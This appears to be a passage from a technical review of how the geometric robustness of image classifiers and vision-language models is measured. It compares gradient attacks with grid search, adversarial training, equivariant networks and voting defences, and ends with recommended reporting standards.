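Adversarial training means training on the worst transformation that a search finds for each image. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks this way, using five-step spatial PGD as the search, and evaluated them with both spatial PGD and the 775-point grid. The "mixed" networks also trained on the unaltered images. The penalty applies to differences between class scores.

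| Training | Natural | Spatial PGD | Grid | Spatial PGD minus grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 92.19% | 88.84% | 64.26% | 24.58 |
| Worst only | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% | 20.13 |
| Mixed, with penalty | 89.70% | 88.15% | 77.72% | 10.43 |

Adding the penalty to mixed training seems to reduce robustness by 0.69 points when measured with spatial PGD, but increases it by 13.46 points when measured with grid search. A researcher who used only spatial PGD would have concluded that the penalty was useless on CIFAR-10, although it was the most effective part of the training.

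Training more networks would not have corrected the wrong ranking, because averaging over more runs makes it look more certain. Chance could explain the 0.69-point gap, which is about twice its standard error. But worst-only training leads the penalised networks by 1.72 points under spatial PGD, which is more than seven standard errors, and trails them by 7.98 points under the grid.

This is partly because spatial PGD lowers the accuracy of these networks by only 1.55 to 3.35 points, so each score stays close to natural accuracy, and the penalised networks have the lowest natural accuracy of the three. They lose 1.80 points less to the attack than the mixed networks, but their natural accuracy is 2.49 points lower.

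Spatial PGD ranks the networks correctly on the other two datasets, but by small margins. On SVHN, the penalised networks also have the highest natural accuracy. On CIFAR-100, their natural accuracy is 2.67 points below that of the mixed networks, but their accuracy under spatial PGD is 1.03 points higher. Spatial PGD greatly understates the penalty's benefit on both datasets. The gain over mixed training on SVHN is 7.61 points under the grid but 0.66 under spatial PGD, and on CIFAR-100 it is 19.18 points under the grid but 1.03 under spatial PGD.

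Arithmetic doesn't explain why spatial PGD overstates the robustness of the unpenalised networks so much more than that of the penalised ones. Perhaps the unpenalised networks, all trained against a short gradient search, learned to handle mainly the transformations that such a search reaches, while the penalty made the other networks' outputs more uniform across the remaining transformations too. Testing this would require running spatial PGD on networks trained with randomly drawn transformations, and Yang and colleagues report no such results.

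The grid comparison is also biased, because Yang and colleagues chose the penalty strength by grid accuracy on the test set, which inflates the penalised networks' accuracy. This bias is unlikely to account for a 13-point difference, because penalised networks beat unpenalised ones over a wide range of strengths.

### Does training against pixel changes harm spatial robustness?

Engstrom and colleagues also tested classifiers trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The table gives the accuracy of these classifiers minus that of the standard ones, in percentage points. Where the number is negative, the ℓ∞ training seems to do harm.

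| Dataset | Natural | One random draw | Spatial PGD | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −12.41 | −2.60 | −29.45 | −0.75 | +3.22 |
| MNIST | −0.66 | −6.21 | +1.39 | −22.14 | −24.82 |

On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training looks very harmful under spatial PGD, with an accuracy of 33.24% against 62.69% for standard training. Under grid search, ℓ∞ training has a small advantage, with 6.02% against 2.80%. On MNIST, ℓ∞ training instead looks slightly better under spatial PGD (81.23% against 79.84%), but under grid search the ℓ∞ classifier gets only 1.20% of images right, compared with 26.02% for the standard one.

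Spatial PGD favours ℓ∞ training on one dataset and penalises it on another, so its results can't be corrected by assuming a bias in one direction. On CIFAR-10 it finds 38% as many errors as grid search for the standard classifier and 71% as many for the ℓ∞-trained one. On MNIST the figures are 27% and 19%. Training against pixel changes may smooth the loss on CIFAR-10, which would let gradient ascent get further, and may enlarge the flat regions where the search stalls on MNIST. Both explanations are conjecture, and the second is proposed partly because the first doesn't fit the MNIST results.

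The grid's result on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. In a separate experiment on border filling, Engstrom and colleagues report grid accuracies of 8.08% for the standard classifier and 7.20% for the ℓ∞ one, with the same black filling and natural accuracies as before. They don't explain why these differ from the earlier grid figures. With reflected borders, the accuracies are 5.37% and 12.89%, so it is unclear whether ℓ∞ training helps or hurts slightly on CIFAR-10. But in all these grid results both classifiers fail on at least 87% of images, and the 29-point harm appears only under the gradient attack. The 25-point harm on MNIST is much more certain, since to erase it a better search would have to break nearly all the images that the standard classifier still gets right.

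Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement and the Relationship Between Low- and High-Dimensional Adversarial Attacks*, studied the same question by changing the training data. They used a version of CIFAR-10 rebuilt so that the only useful features in each picture were those that a classifier robust to pixel changes relies on. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a grid accuracy of 9.88%, compared with 15.28% after training on the ordinary ones. Its natural accuracy was also 10 points lower, so part of the drop reflects lower accuracy overall, but the rebuilt pictures did not make the network more robust to rotations and shifts.

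### Networks built for equivariance

A network is equivariant to a transformation if transforming the picture changes the network's internal responses in a known way. Designers use this property to make the final answer invariant. Yang and colleagues note that researchers had mostly evaluated such networks on random transformations, and they tested three designs on the grid:

- G-ResNet44 applies each filter at four quarter turns and in mirror image.
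- The Equivariant Transformer changes the picture's coordinates so that transformations such as rotation become shifts.
- The Spatial Transformer Network (STN) has a small extra network that predicts a transformation and applies it to the picture before classification.

The ordinary network is a ResNet-32. All figures are grid accuracies.

| Network | SVHN, no rotations in training | SVHN, random rotations | CIFAR-10, no rotations in training | CIFAR-10, random rotations |
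|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.85% | 82.60% | 9.52% | 58.29% |
| G-ResNet44 | 25.12% | 84.90% | 16.85% | 71.64% |
| Equivariant Transformer | 13.15% | 84.21% | – | – |
| STN | 36.68% | 79.28% | – | – |
| Ordinary, with penalty | – | 90.69% | – | 73.50% |

When trained without rotations, the equivariant networks are far from robust, and one does worse than the ordinary network. This weakness does not show up in natural accuracy. On SVHN, the four networks in the first column have natural accuracies between 95.48% and 96.07%, but their grid accuracies range from 13% to 37%.

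G-ResNet44 is exactly equivariant to 90-degree rotations, apart from border and subsampling effects. This guarantee helps little against these attacks because they rotate images by at most 30 degrees, and equivariance to 90-degree rotations doesn't imply equivariance to smaller ones.

The design still helps when the training set includes rotations, by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on SVHN. An ordinary network trained on one random transformation per image does even better with the penalty on predicted probabilities added. Replacing the random draw with a search raises the best grid accuracies to 92.71% on SVHN and 78.93% on CIFAR-10.

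The penalty leads G-ResNet44 by nearly 6 points on SVHN but by less than 2 on CIFAR-10, where tuning on the test set could account for some of the lead. Yang and colleagues didn't train the equivariant networks with the penalty, and they mention combining the two as future work. Their results show that networks don't need the special designs to reach this level of robustness, though the designs might add to it.

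Wang and Horne later used the same 775-point grid on CIFAR-10 with random rotations in training. They obtained 35.42% for a ResNet-50, 53.19% for a G-ResNet and 67.47% for an STN. The STN figure is new, because Yang and colleagues had failed to train the STN to an acceptable natural accuracy on this dataset. The G-ResNet beats the ordinary network in both studies, but the figures for the same type of network differ by about 20 points. The studies use different network depths and training recipes, so using the same attack isn't enough to make figures from separate papers comparable.

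### A two-stage network that needs to know the attack

Because an STN is hard to train as a whole, Yang and colleagues also built a version with two separate stages. One ResNet-32 predicts the shift and angle of a transformed picture. A second ResNet-32, trained on random rotations and shifts, classifies the straightened picture. They tested two ways of straightening the picture.

Suppose the attack turns a picture by 20 degrees and the first network predicts 18. The first method subtracts the prediction from the attack's true angle and turns the original picture once, by the remaining 2 degrees. The second method turns the attacked picture back by 18 degrees. Both results are tilted by 2 degrees, but the second picture has been interpolated twice and has lost the parts that left the frame.

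| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract from the attack's parameters | 90.95% | 83.05% |
| Turn the attacked picture back | 64.91% | 44.88% |
| Classifier without straightening | 82.60% | 58.29% |

The 83.05% is higher than the grid accuracy of any other CIFAR-10 network discussed so far. But no deployed classifier could achieve it, because the method needs the original picture and the parameters the attacker chose. A real system receives only the transformed picture. In that case, the second method makes the classifier worse than it would be without straightening.

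The prediction network may also benefit from the black wedges that a rotation leaves at the borders, because their shape reveals the angle. Yang and colleagues trained another version on pictures with reflected borders, and it scored 84.31% with the first method and 42.84% with the second. They caution that these figures can't be compared with those of their other networks. But the large gap between the two methods remains, so the main cause of the high score is access to the original picture.

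### Random scores, borders and angle ranges

In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet results, training on randomly transformed pictures raised accuracy by 5.21 points when the test transformations were drawn at random, but by only 1.48 points when grid search chose the worst case. A study that tested only random draws would therefore have overstated the gain in worst-case robustness. The training also lowered accuracy on untransformed pictures by 10 points.

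The results are worse for shifts alone. Accuracy under one random shift fell by 3 points, from 73.24% to 70.27%, but accuracy under the worst shift on the grid fell by nearly 15, from 60.42% to 45.72%. A network trained without the usual random cropping scored almost the same, 45.17%. The transformed pictures may therefore have replaced the cropping instead of adding to it, but this is conjecture, and Engstrom and colleagues do not discuss it.

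The choice of border filling can also reverse a ranking. In the CIFAR-10 experiment below, each row gives the grid accuracies of one fixed network trained on random rotations and shifts, and only the filling used during the attack changes within a row.

| Filling during training | Black borders in the attack | Reflected borders in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Reflected | 41.46% | 53.95% |
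| Both, alternating at random | 56.95% | 52.60% |

Each of the first two networks outscores the other by more than 13 points under the filling it trained with. A study that tests only black borders therefore partly measures whether a network trained with them. Training on both fillings lowers the score by about 3 points under black borders and 1 under reflected ones, but avoids the large losses.

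The black-canvas experiment, where a margin keeps the whole picture in view, is harder to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues retrained the networks on the padded pictures, so the differences in results can't be attributed to border filling alone. On ImageNet with the canvas, training on transformed pictures raises grid accuracy from 15.38% to 28.51%, a gain of 13 points compared with 1.5 without it. With ordinary black filling, the wider augmentation range (up to 40 degrees) leads the narrower one by about 1 point, but on the canvas it trails by 6. The wider-range network's natural accuracy was also only 49.20% on the canvas, compared with 66.19% without it, so the retraining may have gone badly.

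The allowed range of angles matters more than the number of grid points, at least in Wang and Horne's results on CIFAR-10. All the networks they tested were trained with random rotations, and the shifts go up to 3 pixels.

| Attack | Points tried | ResNet-50 | G-ResNet | STN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles up to 10° | 31 | 83.24% | 87.61% | 87.67% |
| Angles up to 30° | 31 | 58.75% | 75.38% | 86.10% |
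| Shifts, angles up to 10° | 775 | 67.78% | 75.70% | 77.01% |
| Shifts, angles up to 30° | 135 | 39.71% | 56.06% | 69.47% |
| Shifts, angles up to 30° | 775 | 35.42% | 53.19% | 67.47% |

Enlarging the grid from 135 to 775 points lowers accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. Widening the rotation range from 10 to 30 degrees with the 775-point grid lowers it by 32 percentage points for the ResNet-50, 23 for the G-ResNet and 10 for the STN. A study that used rotations of up to 10 degrees would find no difference between the G-ResNet and the STN, while one that used rotations of up to 30 degrees would find a difference of nearly 11 percentage points.

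Both results are valid because they measure robust accuracy over different ranges, so a claim that two designs are "equally robust to rotation" is incomplete without the range. The small gaps in the table also deserve little weight, since Wang and Horne report the best result over several learning rates and, for the two special designs, over two network depths.

### Classifiers that vote over random transformations

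Engstrom and colleagues tested a defence that needs no retraining. It classifies several randomly transformed copies of each input, with shifts of up to 5% of the picture size and rotations of up to 15 degrees, and returns the most common answer. On CIFAR-10, voting raised the grid accuracy of the best network, trained on the worst of ten draws from a wider range of transformations, from 71.15% to 81.52%. On ImageNet, the highest grid accuracy rose from 52.76% to 56.45%. But voting lowered the standard MNIST classifier's grid accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80% and the standard CIFAR-10 classifier's natural accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%.

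Engstrom and colleagues point out that if an attacker rotates an image by 30 degrees and voting rotates it by up to 15 more, the classifier receives images rotated by up to 45 degrees. This may be why networks trained on the wider range gain more from voting. On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training on the narrower range beats the same training on the wider range by 2.53 points without voting but by only 0.22 with it.

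A voting classifier can give different answers to the same picture, so its grid accuracy depends on details that don't matter for an ordinary classifier. Suppose that at every grid point each random version has an 80% chance of the right answer, and that there are only two classes. A vote of 11 versions is then right 98.8% of the time. But the grid holds 775 votes, and if each uses fresh draws, the chance that all of them are right is

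0.988345^775 ≈ 0.0001

The image almost certainly counts as an error, even though any single query would nearly always get the right answer. But with 101 versions per vote, a wrong majority is so rare that it almost certainly counts as correct.

Engstrom and colleagues do not state how many versions of each image their voting classifiers used, or whether they drew new versions at every grid point. This makes the classifiers' grid accuracies hard to reproduce. These accuracies may also understate robustness to a single attempt by an attacker, because a grid search with new draws at every point has 775 opportunities to produce an error by chance.

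### How studies of 2025 and 2026 score robustness

Recent studies of invariant architectures and vision-language models mostly test a fixed set of transformations. The few discussed here are too small a sample to show what the whole field does, but they score their results in quite different ways.

*Alias-Free ViT* comes closest to a worst-case test, using grids of 169 cyclic shifts, which wrap the image around its edges. Its figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy for cyclic shifts and do not cover rotations or shifts that bring new content into the frame.

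Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, revive the STN for vision transformers. Their network predicts the rotation, scale and other parts of a transformation separately, and straightens the picture it receives, as a deployed system would have to. They measure robustness by averaging accuracy over a fixed set of rotated and rescaled copies of each test picture. With slanted pictures added, their best version scores 96.5% on photographs of European moths, against 95.1% for a classifier trained on transformed pictures.

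An average of this kind says little about how many pictures the classifier gets right in every copy. If a classifier has average accuracy a over m copies of each picture, the share of pictures that it gets right in all copies lies between

1 − m(1 − a) (or 0, if this is negative) and a

Schmidt and colleagues use sets of order 16. If this means 16 copies per picture, the share of pictures classified correctly in every copy is between 44.0% and 96.5% for their network and between 21.6% and 95.1% for its rival. The share is at the lower end if every error falls on a different picture, and at the upper end if the errors all fall on the same few pictures. The ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the averages which classifier is better in the worst case. The averages do support the narrower claim that Schmidt and colleagues' network is more accurate on a typical copy.

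The distinction matters in another of their experiments, in which they put their straightening network in front of a fixed classifier of rotated digits. For the digit 2, the classifier's worst class, straightening corrected 4,510 of 4,991 errors but also turned 372 of 4,297 right answers into wrong ones. Average accuracy improves greatly, but a picture that was classified correctly at one angle may now be misclassified at that angle. Only a count for each picture would show how often this happens.

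Wani and colleagues report two scores for vision-language models. The share of pictures whose answer changes at least once is the closer of the two to a worst case, but it depends on the number of attempts. Each picture gets eight horizontal shifts, two rotations and one rescaling. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a single rotation changes the answer twice as often as a single shift, but rotations and shifts change the answer at least once for almost the same share of pictures, because each picture gets four times as many shifts. Rescaling changes more answers per attempt than shifting does (7.9% against 6.2%), but it changes the answer at least once for fewer pictures (7.9% against 16.8%). This share therefore can't be used to rank the kinds of change by how dangerous they are.

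Every model gets the same kinds of change, so comparisons between models are fairer. Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't more robust, and in each of three model families they find a larger model whose answers change on more pictures. But stability doesn't require accuracy, since a model that always chose option A would have perfectly stable answers. Of the eight models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B has the most stable answers, with at least one change of any kind, including text written on the picture, altering its answer on 19.9% of pictures. It is also the least accurate, at 33.0%, when guessing among four options would give 25%.

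The published counts place Qwen3-VL-2B's worst-case accuracy over the eight tested shifts between about 45% and 59%. The model answers 61.7% of questions correctly on unaltered pictures, and shifts change its answer on 16.8% of pictures. If it answered all of those correctly at first, 44.9% would stay right under every shift. The upper limit comes from the 694 changes from right to wrong. Each picture gets eight shifts, so these changes must involve at least 87 of the roughly 3,500 pictures, or 2.5%, which leaves at most 59.2%. The number of pictures with at least one change from right to wrong would give the exact figure.

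A fixed set of transformations can prove that a model is fragile, since one verified error is enough. It can also support a claim about average accuracy if the study reports how the set was chosen. Neither a fixed set nor a random sample can establish that a model is invariant over a continuous range. That requires a proof, such as the one that adaptive subsampling preserves whole-pixel cyclic shifts, and the claim then extends only to the transformations that the proof covers.

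### What a study needs to report

Since an attack can only overstate robust accuracy, a comparison of two classifiers depends mainly on the apparent winner. Suppose that A scores a, B scores b, and a is higher. B's true robust accuracy is at most b, so any error in B's score only makes A's lead larger. Leaving aside sampling error, A is truly better if

e_A < a − b

An evaluator with limited computing power should therefore spend it on attacking the apparent winner.

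On CIFAR-10, the penalised networks of Yang and colleagues lead worst-only training by 7.98 points under grid search. This ranking is wrong only if the grid overstates the penalised networks' accuracy by at least that much, and the 7,500-point grid lowered the score of a similar penalised network by 1.31 points. Under spatial PGD, worst-only training leads by 1.72 points, but the grid search shows that PGD overstates its accuracy by at least 20.13 points. A grid search on the worst-only networks alone would have been enough to discredit the PGD ranking.

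The cases above imply a minimum that a reader needs in order to interpret a claim of invariance:

1. **The attack space.** The study should give the limits in pixels and degrees, the picture size, the interpolation rule and the border filling, for training as well as testing. Changing the angle range or the filling was enough to change which network looked best.
2. **Natural, random and worst-case accuracy on the same images.** Worst-case accuracy should count an image as correct only if the classifier is right on every version tried, including the unaltered one. Rates of changed answers can accompany this figure but not replace it.
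3. **The search.** For a grid, this means every value tried, and for random sampling, the number of draws. A gradient attack also needs its loss, step sizes with units, number of steps and starts, and the rule for choosing which point to return. All the classifiers in a comparison should face the same search.
4. **A denser check on the winner.** If the full test set is too expensive, a few hundred images are enough to reveal a large overestimate. The denser grid should contain all the points of the first one.
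5. **What the classifier receives.** The defence should get only the transformed picture, without the attack's parameters. If it uses random draws, the study should give their number and state whether they change between queries.
6. **Uncertainty and selection.** The study should report the number of images, the number of networks trained and the spread between them, and should choose training settings on images outside the test set.

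A dense grid search may be too expensive for a closed vision-language model with per-query fees, but the evaluator can still publish the model's answer to every picture under every transformation tried. Other researchers could then compute any of these scores, add their own transformations, and count a picture as an error if either search found a transformation that made the model answer wrongly.
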